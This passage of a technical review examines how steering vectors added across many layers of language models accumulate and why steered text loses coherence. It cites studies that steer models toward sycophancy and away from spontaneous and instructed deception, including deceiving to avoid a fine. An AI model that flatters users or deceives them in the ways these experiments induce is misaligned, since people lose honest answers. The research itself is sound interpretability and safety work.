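Of 484 successful corrections read by hand, 74% were free of obvious defects, 16% contained repetition and 4% were nonsensical. The paper reports no similar count for the steered answers before correction, so the second vector may not have caused these defects. But if clean text was equally common whether or not the behaviour survived, only a little over half of all attempts restored the property, kept the behaviour and produced clean text.

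## What happens when many layers are steered at once?

A researcher can add a steering vector at one layer or at many. The residual stream is a running total, so a vector added at layer 10 is still there when the next one is added at layer 11. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 2 at each of 15 layers. If the vectors all point the same way, their sum has length 30. If they are all at right angles to each other, their sum has a length of only $2\sqrt{15}$, or about 7.7, by Pythagoras' theorem.

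In general, $K$ pushes of length $a$, with an average cosine similarity of $c$ between them, add up to a length of

$$a\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) measured this similarity for six persona traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vectors for layers 13 to 19 had an average similarity of 0.65, and some neighbouring layers reached 0.92. Vectors from early layers were nearly at right angles to each other. At an average similarity of 0.65, the 15 pushes would add up to 24.6, much closer to 30 than to 7.7.

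The running total probably explains much of this similarity, because each layer's vector includes the differences that built up in earlier layers. Adding vectors derived separately at each layer therefore counts the same change many times. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the difference between an honest and a dishonest prompt, so that the difference is 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Steering with all three vectors adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, twice the final difference between the prompts. Over 15 layers, the prompts differ by 15 and the vectors add up to 120.

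These sums measure only the change the researcher adds. Each later block processes the altered stream and may strengthen, cancel or redirect that change before it reaches the output.

### Vectors that no longer fit

Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that if a researcher computes contrast vectors for several layers in advance, steering the early layers changes the activations in the later ones and makes the later layers' vectors less effective.

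For example, suppose that without steering, the activations for the truthful and untruthful prompts differ by (0, 2) at layer 20. Steering at layer 10 changes what the blocks in between compute, so the difference at layer 20 becomes (1.2, 1.6). Both vectors have length 2, but their cosine similarity is 0.8. A researcher who still adds (0, 2) moves the activations only 1.6 along the direction that now separates the two prompts. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to that direction.

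Zou and colleagues address this by steering the earliest chosen layer first, computing the contrast vector for the next one with that change in place, and repeating. This takes more work than computing all the vectors at once.

Their warning was about steering losing its effect, not about text losing coherence. Recomputing the vectors keeps each one suited to the altered residual stream but doesn't limit their combined size, so fifteen well-fitted vectors can still add up to a change large enough to make the text incoherent.

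### Every layer at once

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of steering a whole model. The study concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer of three open models, then added the vectors at either one layer or all of them. They tested the models on 20 prompts that ask for approval of something dubious, such as a plan to propose marriage during a friend's wedding vows. A judging model scored the answers for sycophancy and coherence.

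They divided the push among the layers in three ways. The raw version keeps the vectors' original proportions, so the late layers get most of the push. The equal version gives every layer the same push relative to the normal spread of its activations along the vector. The weighted version measures the push the same way but pushes harder at layers where sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers differ more. Each cell shows sycophancy, then coherence, at a steering strength of 3.

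| Steering | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 / 91.5 | 27.2 / 92.5 | 21.5 / 91.8 |
| Layer 15 only | 49.5 / 89.5 | 34.5 / 93.8 | 48.5 / 89.0 |
| All layers, equal | 68.2 / 89.8 | 50.0 / 89.5 | 61.8 / 89.5 |
| All layers, weighted | 78.0 / 84.2 | 57.8 / 93.0 | 72.8 / 87.2 |
| All layers, raw | 0.0 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

With the raw vectors, all three models repeated a single token over and over. Measuring perplexity would not have revealed this in SmolLM3, because its repetitive outputs had a median perplexity of 1.37, lower than the 1.72 of its readable answers under single-layer steering.

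The number of steered layers can't fully explain the collapse. Yang and colleagues attribute it to changes that compound from layer to layer, but the two rescaled versions also steer every layer, so their changes compound too, and their text stayed readable. How the researcher divides the push among the layers must also matter, and its total size may too.

The rescaled versions produced much more sycophancy than steering layer 15 alone, usually with a small loss of coherence. This is good evidence that steering every layer doesn't have to ruin the text. It is weaker evidence that steering many layers is better than steering one, because the comparison did not hold total steering strength constant. Steering layer 15 alone at a strength of 3 had hardly reduced coherence, so a higher strength might have produced just as much sycophancy. The size of the gains is also uncertain because there were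 only 20 prompts, and the standard error of the single-layer gain was about 7 points on SmolLM3 and Tülu.

Subtracting the vectors worked less well. On SmolLM3, the weighted version lowered sycophancy to 12.0, compared with 16.8 for a single layer, but coherence fell to 29.2. The equal version lowered sycophancy to 13.0, with coherence at 76.2. On the other two models, subtracting at every layer also reduced coherence more than subtracting at one layer. On OLMo 3, it lowered sycophancy further, to 14.2 with the weighted version and 12.5 with the equal one, compared with 20.0 for a single layer. On Tülu, it made almost no difference to sycophancy.

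Izawa and colleagues found the reverse for personas. Their explanation is that steering does most harm when it pushes a model towards text it rarely produces, and this may account for both results. The unsteered models here already scored low on sycophancy, so there was little left to remove, and a strong push to reduce it further would soon lead to unusual text.

### More strength at the same layers

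Another way to study accumulation is to keep the layers fixed and change only the steering strength. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 14 of its 80 layers, from 19 to 32. The study tested whether vectors from models told to deceive also affect models that deceive without being told to, for instance to avoid the fine an honest accident report would bring. It covered both fabrication (making up facts) and omission (leaving them out).

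He took some vectors from the last token of the prompt and others from the tokens of the model's response. Each vector had length 1 at each layer before he multiplied it by the steering strength. The table shows perplexity when he subtracted vectors for instructed fabrication. Without steering, perplexity was 4.81.

| Vector | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
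| From the response | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |
| Random | 4.86–4.90 | 5.12–5.21 | 5.67–5.85 |

The worst result came from adding a vector for uninstructed omission, also taken from the response. Perplexity was 6.16 at a strength of 0.5, 56.78 at 1 and 11,146 at 1.5. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 multiplied perplexity by almost 200, so a developer can't assume that a small increase in strength will do only a little more damage.

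All of these runs steered the same 14 layers, so the differences between them can come from the strength and direction of the vectors, but not from the number of layers. At a strength of 1.5, the fabrication vectors from the prompt and from the response were equally long at every layer, but perplexity was 13.85 with the prompt vectors and 276 with the response vectors. The response vectors may have been more alike from layer to layer, so that their effects added up more, or they may have interfered more with how the model predicts words. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

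The random vectors show that the model can tolerate some pushes of this size, but they may not be a fair comparison for the combined push. Fourteen pushes of strength 1.5 add up to 21 if they all point the same way and to about 5.6 if they are at right angles to each other. If the random vectors were drawn separately for each layer, they would be almost at right angles, while vectors for a real concept tend to resemble those at neighbouring layers. The random control would then match the push at each layer but have a much smaller total.

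Luikham measured these perplexities on existing Wikipedia text, so they show how far steering disturbs ordinary prediction, not how good the model's own answers are. When the steered model's perplexity was 276, a judging model still gave its answers to uninstructed prompts an average coherence of 93 out of 100. But the judge was lenient, giving the answers it rated below 90 an average of about 50, while a person gave the same answers an average of 24.

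Strong steering could also reverse the intended effect. In the scenarios without an instruction to deceive, the average omission score was 49.7. Subtracting the response vector for uninstructed omission lowered it to 37.4 at a strength of 0.5, but raised it to 55.2 at 1 and 75.4 at 1.5. Over the same range, coherence fell from 99 to 56. Incoherent answers tend to leave out the relevant facts, so the judge may have scored incoherence as omission.

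Steering all 14 layers at moderate strength could work without obvious damage. Subtracting the uninstructed-omission vector taken from the prompt at a strength of 1 lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 14.0, with a coherence of 100. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose only to 8.54.

### Adding layers one at a time

Separating the effect of the number of layers from the effect of the total push requires varying one while holding the other steady. Nelwan and Wicaksono come closest to this. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B with one to five layers at a time, at two strength settings. In the first, every layer gets the full push, so each added layer increases the total. In the second, each of the $K$ layers gets $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the full push, so with four layers, each push is half as strong.

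The reduced setting keeps the total constant only if the pushes are at right angles. If they all point the same way, four half-strength pushes add up to two full-strength ones. With an average similarity of 0.65, the total for five layers still grows to 1.9 times a single full-strength push, though this is less than the 4.2 times it reaches when every layer is steered at full strength.

The model answered yes-or-no questions about a persona trait, then explained its answer in up to 200 tokens. The researchers measured the explanations' perplexity with an older outside model, GPT-2-medium, and called a case severe if steering raised perplexity by more than 100. All 942 severe cases occurred at full strength, and 915 of them involved one trait in Llama, the desire to create allies. The table shows how these cases were distributed. Its totals are estimates in multiples of a single full push,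 and they assume that the vectors are equally long and have an average similarity of 0.65.

| Layers | Total at full strength | Severe cases | Total at reduced strength | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 261 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 624 | 1.9 | 0 |

Steering two layers at full strength or five at reduced strength gives about the same estimated total push, and neither setting produced a severe case. The two settings also led to nearly the same choice of layers. For this trait, the total push therefore explains the collapse much better than the number of layers does.

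There were only 100 test questions for each trait, model and setting, so the 624 cases must include several sets of layers tried on the same question. Part of the rise in the counts could come from trying more sets. Using one fixed set of layers for every question gives a cleaner comparison. With the set that had the strongest average effect, perplexity on this trait rose by about 180 with three layers and by over 800 with four.

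The reduced setting also weakened the intended effect. With three layers, it cut each push by 42%, and the gain in the probability of the trait-matching answer fell by about a quarter on Llama. When the researchers chose the best layers for each question, three of these weaker pushes moved Llama's answers about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far as one full-strength push, while their estimated combined length was 1.5 times as great. This rough comparison gives no sign that spreading a push over more layers steers the model more than the extra length would explain, though the two ratios aren't strictly comparable because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

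A final test added the vectors at all 32 layers of both models, at the same steering strength. Llama's trait scores collapsed for every trait, while Aya's stayed within about one point of the unsteered model's, probably because each added vector had a much smaller effect on Aya's output. Nelwan and Wicaksono estimate that the effect was roughly ten times smaller but call this figure provisional. Aya's stability was of little benefit, since steering all 32 layers didn't make the model express the traits more strongly.

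### When extra layers strengthen the wrong effect

Steering more layers can also produce wrong answers in readable text. For the trait of claiming to be conscious, Llama gave the matching answer an average probability of 81.7% without steering. With the same layers steered for every question, the average was 89.2% with one layer, 88.7% with two and 73.6% with three, which is lower than with no steering at all.

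Across 2,400 test runs, this kind of steering turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones when applied to one layer, and 249 when applied to five. With five layers it also corrected 228 wrong answers, for a net loss of 21 correct answers. The model mostly still answered "Yes" or "No", but chose the wrong one.

The vectors seem to make the model more likely to answer "Yes" in general, as well as steering it towards the trait. On Llama, wherever steering the fixed layers worsened results on questions whose matching answer was "No", it improved results on those whose matching answer was "Yes", by about 10 to 19 points. When Yang and colleagues steered single layers strongly towards sycophancy, the models similarly tended to choose "Agree", even where agreeing with the user meant choosing "Disagree".

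Steering more layers would not average out such a flaw, because every layer's vector comes from the same contrastive pairs. Suppose nine layers each push 2 towards the trait and 1 towards "Yes". The totals are 18 and 9, so the push towards "Yes" is still half as large as the push towards the trait. If the flaw pointed in an unrelated direction at each layer, it would add up to only 3. Using more contrastive pairs wouldn't remove the flaw either, unless the new pairs were better balanced.

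Choosing the layers separately for each question avoided most of the harm. Steering the three layers with the largest individual effects on each question raised Llama's average for the consciousness trait to 97.6%. This method requires knowing the desired answer in advance, so nobody could use it in a real application. Steering layers that a small network predicted from the prompt alone still gave 96.2%. At least in readable text, much of the harm came from using the same layers for every input rather than from using three layers.

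### How many layers are useful?

Nelwan and Wicaksono also searched all 4,960 possible sets of three layers for each question. They concentrated on questions where the model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%, which left room for steering to raise it. For a third of these questions on Llama and 61% on Aya, the best set included one of the first three layers, where steering did almost nothing. As the third member of the set, that early layer added only 0.02 points on Llama and 0.15 on Aya. A third member where steering had a real effect added 8.0 points on Llama and 7.3 on Aya.

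Steering two layers was enough for many inputs, but steering a third helped others a lot. On Llama, steering two layers together helped less when their vectors were more similar. This fits the idea that neighbouring layers' vectors make largely the same change.

The researchers used this pattern to decide when to stop adding layers. Their method ranks the layers for each prompt, steers the first one, and keeps adding layers as long as a short trial run shows further movement towards the predicted answer. It also stops if the model no longer puts enough probability on "Yes" and "No". At full strength, it steered an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya.

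Compared with always steering three layers, this method reduced the average rise in perplexity on Llama from 9.4 to 5.6, with little change in the overall effect. For the trait with most of the severe cases, however, using fewer layers reduced both the rise in perplexity, from 45.4 to 20.1, and the gain in the matching answer, which fell by a third, from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

The stopping rule doesn't measure fluency, so it prevents collapse only when the behaviour stops improving before the text breaks down. Across all the tests, steering with this rule had three severe cases of collapse, compared with five for steering three fixed layers. In a simulation of other rules, one that generated text at each step and checked its perplexity had none, but it would make every answer slower.

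### More elaborate vectors at every layer

More precise vectors might reduce the damage from steering many layers. One method, CHaRS, sorts the activations of toxic texts into clusters, since insults and threats may lie in different regions. It gives each cluster its own shift towards the activations of harmless texts, and moves each token's activation by a mixture of these shifts. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) compared CHaRS with adding a plain difference in means at every layer of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B.

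The more complex method was statistically equivalent to the simpler one in all eight tests, which covered both models at two strengths. Equivalence meant a difference of no more than 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

Makarov explains this with a short proof. If $p_i$ is the share of toxic activations in cluster $i$, $D_i$ is the shift for that cluster and $\Delta$ is the difference in means, then

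$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \Delta$$

Suppose 75% of the toxic activations come from insults, with a shift of (4, 0), and 25% come from threats, with a shift of (0, 4). The weighted average of the shifts is (3, 1), which is the difference in means. A token gets a different push only if its mixture differs from 75% insults and 25% threats. With the method's usual settings, the mixtures stayed close to each cluster's share of the activations, so almost every token got nearly the same push as it would from the difference in means.

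Both methods steered every layer, so the result doesn't show whether that is better or worse than steering one. Makarov did find that a poor set of shifts at a single layer can make the text collapse, with no accumulation across layers. He used a version with 32 clusters in which each token mainly followed its nearest clusters. At a strength of 3, this left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the difference in means on Gemma and 51 to 61% less on Granite. When he changed only how sharply the method pairs toxic clusters with harmless ones, the text collapsed at the same strength.

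In this experiment, which method produced more fluent text depended on whether the two were compared at equal strength or at equal toxicity removal. At equal strength, the version with 32 clusters had somewhat higher perplexity than the difference in means, but it also removed more toxicity. When Makarov raised the strength of the difference in means until it removed as much toxicity, the version with 32 clusters was slightly more fluent.

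At equal strength per layer, steering 15 layers will usually harm the text more than steering one, simply because the total push is stronger. To find out whether the number of layers itself matters, a researcher would need to raise the strength at the single layer until both methods changed the behaviour equally, then compare the coherence of the answers.

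## Why does steered text fall apart?

A larger total push usually does more damage, but the direction of the push and the text the model has already written also matter. In Luikham's experiment, vectors from the response did far more damage than vectors of the same length from the prompt. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but much of the evidence for them is indirect.

### The prompt's share of the activation

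Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so it responds to proportions and not to absolute size. Suppose an activation has length 10, and steering adds a push of length 30 at right angles to it, as fifteen aligned pushes of length 2 would. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} \approx 31.6$$

Suppose a steering vector of length 30 is added at right angles to an activation of length 10. The result has length 31.6. Normalisation shrinks it back to length 10, which reduces the original content to about 32% of its former size. With a steering vector of length 2, the result has length 10.2, and the original content keeps about 98% of its size.

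The original content is everything the model has computed about the prompt so far, such as that the question is about boiling an egg. The push leaves this content in place, but later blocks may stop responding to it. Suppose a unit in the next MLP outputs zero unless its input is above 1, and the egg content normally gives it an input of 2. After a push of 2, the input is 1.96 and the unit still responds. After a push of 30, the input is 0.63 and the unit outputs zero, unless the steering vector happens to activate it.

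A long stream also makes it harder for later blocks to correct the damage. If a block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10, the added vector is 45% as long as the result. If the stream has length 31.6, the same vector is only 16% as long as the result.

The effect of steering also depends on the angle between the push and the activation. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the push is usually close to perpendicular. If it pointed in exactly the same direction as the activation, it would leave the activation's proportions unchanged, and normalisation would cancel the steering completely.

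*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) supports the idea that relative size matters. When steering the tense and aspect of verbs, it found that Llama-8B needed much lower steering strengths than Qwen-7B, whose activations generally have larger norms. This result concerns the strength needed for steering to work, so it is only indirect evidence about when steering does harm.

If this dilution were the only cause of damage, any two vectors of the same length and at the same angle to the activation would do equal harm. Luikham found much milder effects with random vectors, which makes this unlikely. However, the random pushes may have added up to less across layers, so a test at a single layer would be cleaner.

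### Which words the vector favours

As the prompt's influence shrinks, the output depends more on which tokens the vector itself makes likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse this in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate group of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. When they steer it with a difference in means, the probability of a token $z$ becomes

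$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't.

Suppose the next token in the egg answer could be "set", "watch" or "careful", and their values of $M$ for the concept of caution are 0, 1 and 2.

| Steering strength | "set" | "watch" | "careful" |
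|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

"Watch" belongs to the intended concept, but as steering gets stronger its probability rises and then falls, because "careful" has a higher $M$ and eventually takes most of the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. So there is a range of strengths at which the model favours the concept but several words remain likely. The researchers report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions.

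This would explain why strong steering often makes a model repeat one word. When Izawa and colleagues steered an answer about recycling toward humour, it became mostly the word "like", which is probably more common in their joking examples than in their neutral ones.

The simplified model has no normalisation, but a real transformer should behave similarly. Later blocks read normalised inputs, which limits how much they can add to the stream. As the steering strength grows, the vector outweighs everything else in the stream, and the next-token probabilities approach the same fixed values for every prompt. The model then repeats one token if that token has most of the probability, while random sampling produces a string of unrelated words if many tokens share it.

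### Can normalisation limit the damage?

Normalisation also limits the damage from steering, because it stops a large change to the activations from reaching the next block at full size. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) argue this for text-to-music models in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*. They steer the output of attention blocks, and the normalisation layer that follows brings the altered activations back towards the statistics they had during training.

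In tests on the music model Ace-Step, no steering method tested changed sound quality by more than 0.16 on an automatic score from 1 to 10. The unsteered model scored 7.40. At full strength, steering all layers lowered the score by 0.05 with a difference in means and by 0.15 with a sparser vector. Steering only two layers that control musical concepts raised it by 0.10 with the difference in means and lowered it by 0.01 with the sparser vector.

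This shows that steering can leave quality almost intact, but it doesn't show that normalisation is the reason. There was no comparison without the normalisation layers, and the language models that collapsed in earlier experiments have them too. Staniszewski and colleagues also capped the strength so that steering changed the music no more than a different prompt would, and they expect quality to fall at much higher strengths.

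*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) isolates the effect of normalisation more directly, although it measures a vector's benefit and not its harm. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained for layer 24 worked worse than those for neighbouring layers. Adding the vector just after the next layer's normalisation, instead of before it, largely restored performance. Normalisation can therefore weaken a vector's useful effects as well as its harmful ones.

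### Activations that ordinary text doesn't produce

A model learns to process the activations that its training text produces. Those activations may fill only a small part of activation space, a region researchers call the activation manifold. Steering can push an activation outside this region, and the later layers were not trained to process activations from there.

Suppose natural activations lie on a circle of radius 10, and a researcher wants to move one from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The steering vector is (−10, 10). Adding it at full strength puts the activation exactly on the circle. Half strength puts it at (5, 5), which is 2.9 inside the circle, and double strength puts it at (−10, 20), which is 12.4 outside. Adding the same vector at full strength to an activation that starts at (0, 10) also gives (−10, 20), so a strength that suits one prompt can be far too high for another.

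Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this picture into a formula. They assume that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold, and they call this reliability validity. For a positive steering strength $m$, they model it as

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Validity is highest at the steering strength $m_+$, where the steered activation meets the manifold. $L$ and $p$ determine how quickly validity falls as the strength moves above or below $m_+$. Negative strengths have their own values for these three parameters.

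They then use $D(m)$ to predict two things. Preference is how strongly the model favours an answer that shows the concept over one that doesn't, and utility is its ability to give a valid answer of either kind. Both are log-odds:

$$\text{preference} = (am + b)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = b'\,D(m) + c'$$

Steering harder increases $am$ but reduces $D(m)$, so preference can rise and then fall. For example, if $m_+$ is 0, $L$ is 4, $p$ and $a$ are 1, and $b$ and $c$ are 0, preference is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 1.0 at 2, 0.8 at 4 and 0.47 at 8, while utility declines throughout. The recycling answer followed roughly this pattern.

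The curves fit measurements from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most tests (1 is a perfect fit). Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled up changes to the weights instead of adding a vector, so the loss of quality isn't unique to steering vectors.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The utility curve has eight adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves with a single peak. Xu and colleagues also never measured the distance from the manifold. The dilution calculation even gives a curve of the same form. If an activation has length 10 and a perpendicular push has length $m$, the share of its size that the original content keeps is

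$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100 + m^2}} = \left(1 + \frac{m^2}{100}\right)^{-1/2}$$

This is $D(m)$ with $m_+ = 0$, $L = 100$ and $p = 1/2$, so we can't tell from the fit whether text breaks down because its activations are unfamiliar or because the prompt's content has become too weak.

The utility measure can also make a steered model appear less able than it is. It is the combined probability of two reference answers, one with the concept and one without, so a steered model that writes a good answer in different words will score lower.

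Two other papers offer some support for the manifold explanation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests an architecture whose later layers keep only the strongest features of an activation, so they can discard parts that steering has pushed off the manifold. A model with this architecture reached a higher peak concept score than a standard model (about 0.23 against 0.18), and its fluency fell more slowly as steering strength increased. But the two models also differ in other ways, and these differences may explain the results instead.

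*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces FLAS, which learns to move an activation in several steps, each in a new direction. The paths it learned were curved, as one would expect if natural activations lie on a curved surface. But following a curve isn't enough to preserve text quality, since FLAS still made answers less relevant in the tests described earlier.

### Why an impossible activation can still give good text

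*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that steering moves a model's activations outside the set that prompts can produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt produces one particular activation at a given token and layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and no prompt can produce the activations between them.

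The paper shows that adding a difference in means to an activation has probability zero of producing exactly the activation of some prompt. The probability is over the model's random initial weights, and an earlier result extends the argument to trained models. Someone could still choose a vector that makes one steered activation match another prompt's activation, but the paper proves that the two almost surely differ again at the next token.

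The experiments used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. A search algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers picked the token with the closest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths.

None of this proves that steered text must get worse. The theorems apply to a push of length one millionth, which would hardly change the output, as well as to one of length 30. Similarly, a point chosen at random on a ruler will almost never land exactly on a millimetre mark, but it may be very close to one. The paper's examples of steered answers are also readable.

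Researchers would need to know how far a steered activation is from natural ones, and how later layers respond to that distance, to predict how much steering will damage the text. The paper leaves the first question to future work. Its theorems also treat activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, so a small enough steering change could disappear.

### A small part of the vector can do most of the harm

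How much a steering vector degrades text may depend less on its overall length than on how much of it lies along a few sensitive directions. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) look for these directions by measuring curvature.

Azizi and colleagues treat steering vectors as positions in a landscape whose height is a loss. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with a token typical of the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes, and it can differ by direction. On the floor of a narrow gorge, for example, a person can walk a long way along the river without climbing, but a few steps to the side lead up a steep wall. A sharp direction is one in which the loss curves strongly, so a small change to the vector can change the output a lot.

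They calculate this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector. For a vector with parts $v_i$ along directions with curvatures $\lambda_i$, the effect of curvature is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i v_i^2$$

Suppose a vector of length 10 has a part of length 2 along a direction with a curvature of 100. The rest has a length of 9.8 and lies along directions with a curvature of 1. The high-curvature part makes up only 4% of the squared length, but it contributes 200 of the total effect of 248, or 81%. Removing that part shortens the vector by 2%.

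In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, typically 1 to 5% of a difference-in-means vector's squared length lay along the 15 sharpest, or most sensitive, directions. This share is small, but it is larger than the 0.4% or so expected by chance for a random vector, given that the models have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.

Azizi and colleagues then removed the sharp part and compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original vector produced a gap of about 19 nats, a logarithmic unit, so the two models' probabilities for a typical token differed by a factor of well over 100 million. Removing the sharp part, which was 2.6% of the vector's squared length, left a quarter to a third of the gap. Their claim that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of the gap is therefore too strong.

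Removing the sharp part also improved the intended behaviour in all 25 tests on longer answers. These tests scored sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, but didn't measure coherence directly. The clearest evidence about coherence comes from the refusal tests, where steering along only the sharp part at a strength of 5 made 70 to 100% of the output incoherent.

The method measures curvature at a strength of 1 and from the first token of the answer, so it may miss directions that become harmful only at higher strengths or later in the text. It still offers a good explanation for why two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage.

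### Zero is not always a normal value

Projection can damage text for a different reason. It sets part of an activation to zero, which is harmless only if zero is close to a normal value for that part. In the toy honesty example, every original activation had a positive score, even the dishonest ones, so projection moved new activations to a score of zero, which none of the originals had.

The gap can be much larger in a real model. Suppose the value along some direction is between 38 and 42 in all ordinary text, and the concept accounts only for the variation within that range. Setting the value to 40 changes an activation by at most 2, while setting it to zero changes the activation by about 40 and removes a roughly constant value that the later layers have always received.

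Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that many steering methods assume, without justification, that a concept is absent when its measurement is zero. "Affine" means that the concept is measured from a reference point that need not be zero. When they used projection on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, the model wrote strings of digits, symbols and word fragments. It wrote coherent text when they used a reference point taken from real examples.

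The activations in that model suggested that projection changed them unusually strongly, unlike in Llama 2. This would explain why projection often leaves text intact in other models. Marshall and colleagues show the collapse in only one model. A wrong reference point also can't explain why adding a vector breaks text, because addition doesn't set anything to zero.

### Unwanted features in the vector

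A vector can also damage text because it contains more than the intended concept. Suppose a vector for humour has length 1 and includes 0.3 of a feature that marks casual speech. The side effect may be unnoticeable at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 10 the casual feature rises by 3 and the answer fills up with slang and filler words.

If the extra features are natural ones, such as informality or vagueness, the model should write text that is readable but wrong for the task. This explanation fits both the increases in ambiguity and contradiction that Adarsh and colleagues found and Izawa and colleagues' success with steering only a few attention heads.

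Xu and colleagues assume that the steering direction is almost at right angles to the direction for general ability, so their formula for utility has no term like $am$. Unwanted features would undermine this assumption if they added part of the ability direction to the vector. Utility would then change in proportion to strength as well as through validity, and its peak would move away from zero strength. In their experiments, utility usually peaked near zero, which is some evidence that the vectors they tested didn't directly change general ability by much.

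Unwanted features and sharp directions may partly be the same thing. Azizi and colleagues think the sharp directions carry surface features such as wording and answer format, which vary from one input to the next. If they are right, removing the sharp directions from the vector works because it removes these features too.

### One bad token leads to another

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own output. Suppose steering makes it write "Be careful with the water and be" where it would normally have written "Be careful with the water and set a timer". After that second "be", "careful" is the likely next word. Once the phrase has appeared twice, the model has a pattern to follow, so the repetition can continue even if steering stops.

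Small risks per token add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.01% chance of sending the text off course, about 5% of 500-token answers will go wrong. If steering raises that chance to 1%, more than 99% will go wrong. These figures assume a constant risk, but each strange token is likely to raise the risk for the next one.

Steering also accumulates across tokens. The attention blocks read information from earlier tokens, so if those tokens were steered, the current token receives their altered activations as well as its own steering vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how this accumulation can make activations drift in length or direction, which leads to repetition and higher perplexity.

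Azizi and colleagues measured how the gap between the steered and unsteered models changed from token to token. At a strength of 3, the gap roughly doubled over the answer on Qwen2.5-7B and grew 3.8 times over 100 tokens on Mistral-7B. With the sharp part removed, it grew 2.5 times on Mistral. Feedback would produce this growth, but the altered activations of earlier tokens could also produce it without any badly chosen word.

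Feedback can't be the original cause, because something has to produce the first bad token. Luikham also measured perplexity on existing text, where the model had no mistakes of its own to build on. Steering can therefore disrupt prediction severely before feedback begins.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A very strong push dilutes the prompt's content and probably also moves the activation off the manifold, and feedback makes the damage from either worse. The explanations differ on what makes a vector harmful at moderate strength. Dilution depends only on the vector's length and its angle to the activation. In the other explanations for damage from adding a vector, the harm also depends on where the vector moves the activation, which sensitive directions it contains, or which extra features it carries.

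A useful experiment would be to steer one layer with one vector, at the strength where the text just begins to break down, then make one change at a time and see whether the text recovers.

| Change | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| Use a random vector with the same length and angle to the activation | Dilution isn't the main cause |
| Remove the sharp part, then restore the vector's length | Sensitive directions are a main cause |
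| Move the steered activation back to the manifold | Leaving the manifold is a main cause |
| Remove features such as topic and format, then restore the vector's length | Unwanted features are a main cause |
| Measure prediction on well-written text instead of the model's own answer | Feedback does much of the damage |

All the comparisons except the first and last need to keep the intended behaviour equally strong, because otherwise a change could improve the text just by cancelling the steering. The second and fourth also need a control that removes a random part of the vector of equal size.

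The third change is the hardest to make, because nobody can list every natural activation. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers a possible tool: a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use, trained on a language model's activations. It can move steered activations back towards natural ones. If this restored the text's quality while the concept's strength, the activation's length and the activation's share of original content all stayed the same, dilution could not explain the improvement.

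## Can behaviour be steered without losing text quality?

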